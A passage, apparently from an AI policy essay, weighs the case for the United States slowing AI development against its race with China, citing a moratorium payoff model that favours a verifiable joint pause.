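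People who favour slowing down reply that a lead is worth less if the leader can't control what it builds, since a catastrophe would hurt both countries. If American developers slowed down, China might slow down too, because followers can learn from a leader's published research and copy its products. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. If it is large, the calculation above overstates how quickly the lead would disappear, but a government that feared losing the race would be rash to rely on this effect.

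The argument from China is much weaker against a slowdown that binds both countries and that each can verify. Trump told reporters in September that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. But if both stopped, the United States would keep its lead. In the moratorium model with a gap of 0.2 and C = 4, the leader's expected payoff is 0.15 if both race and 0.88 if both pause. The laggard's also rises, from −0.50 to 0.12. An American government that accepted these estimates should make a joint pause one of its highest negotiating priorities, provided it could catch China cheating before the lead was gone.
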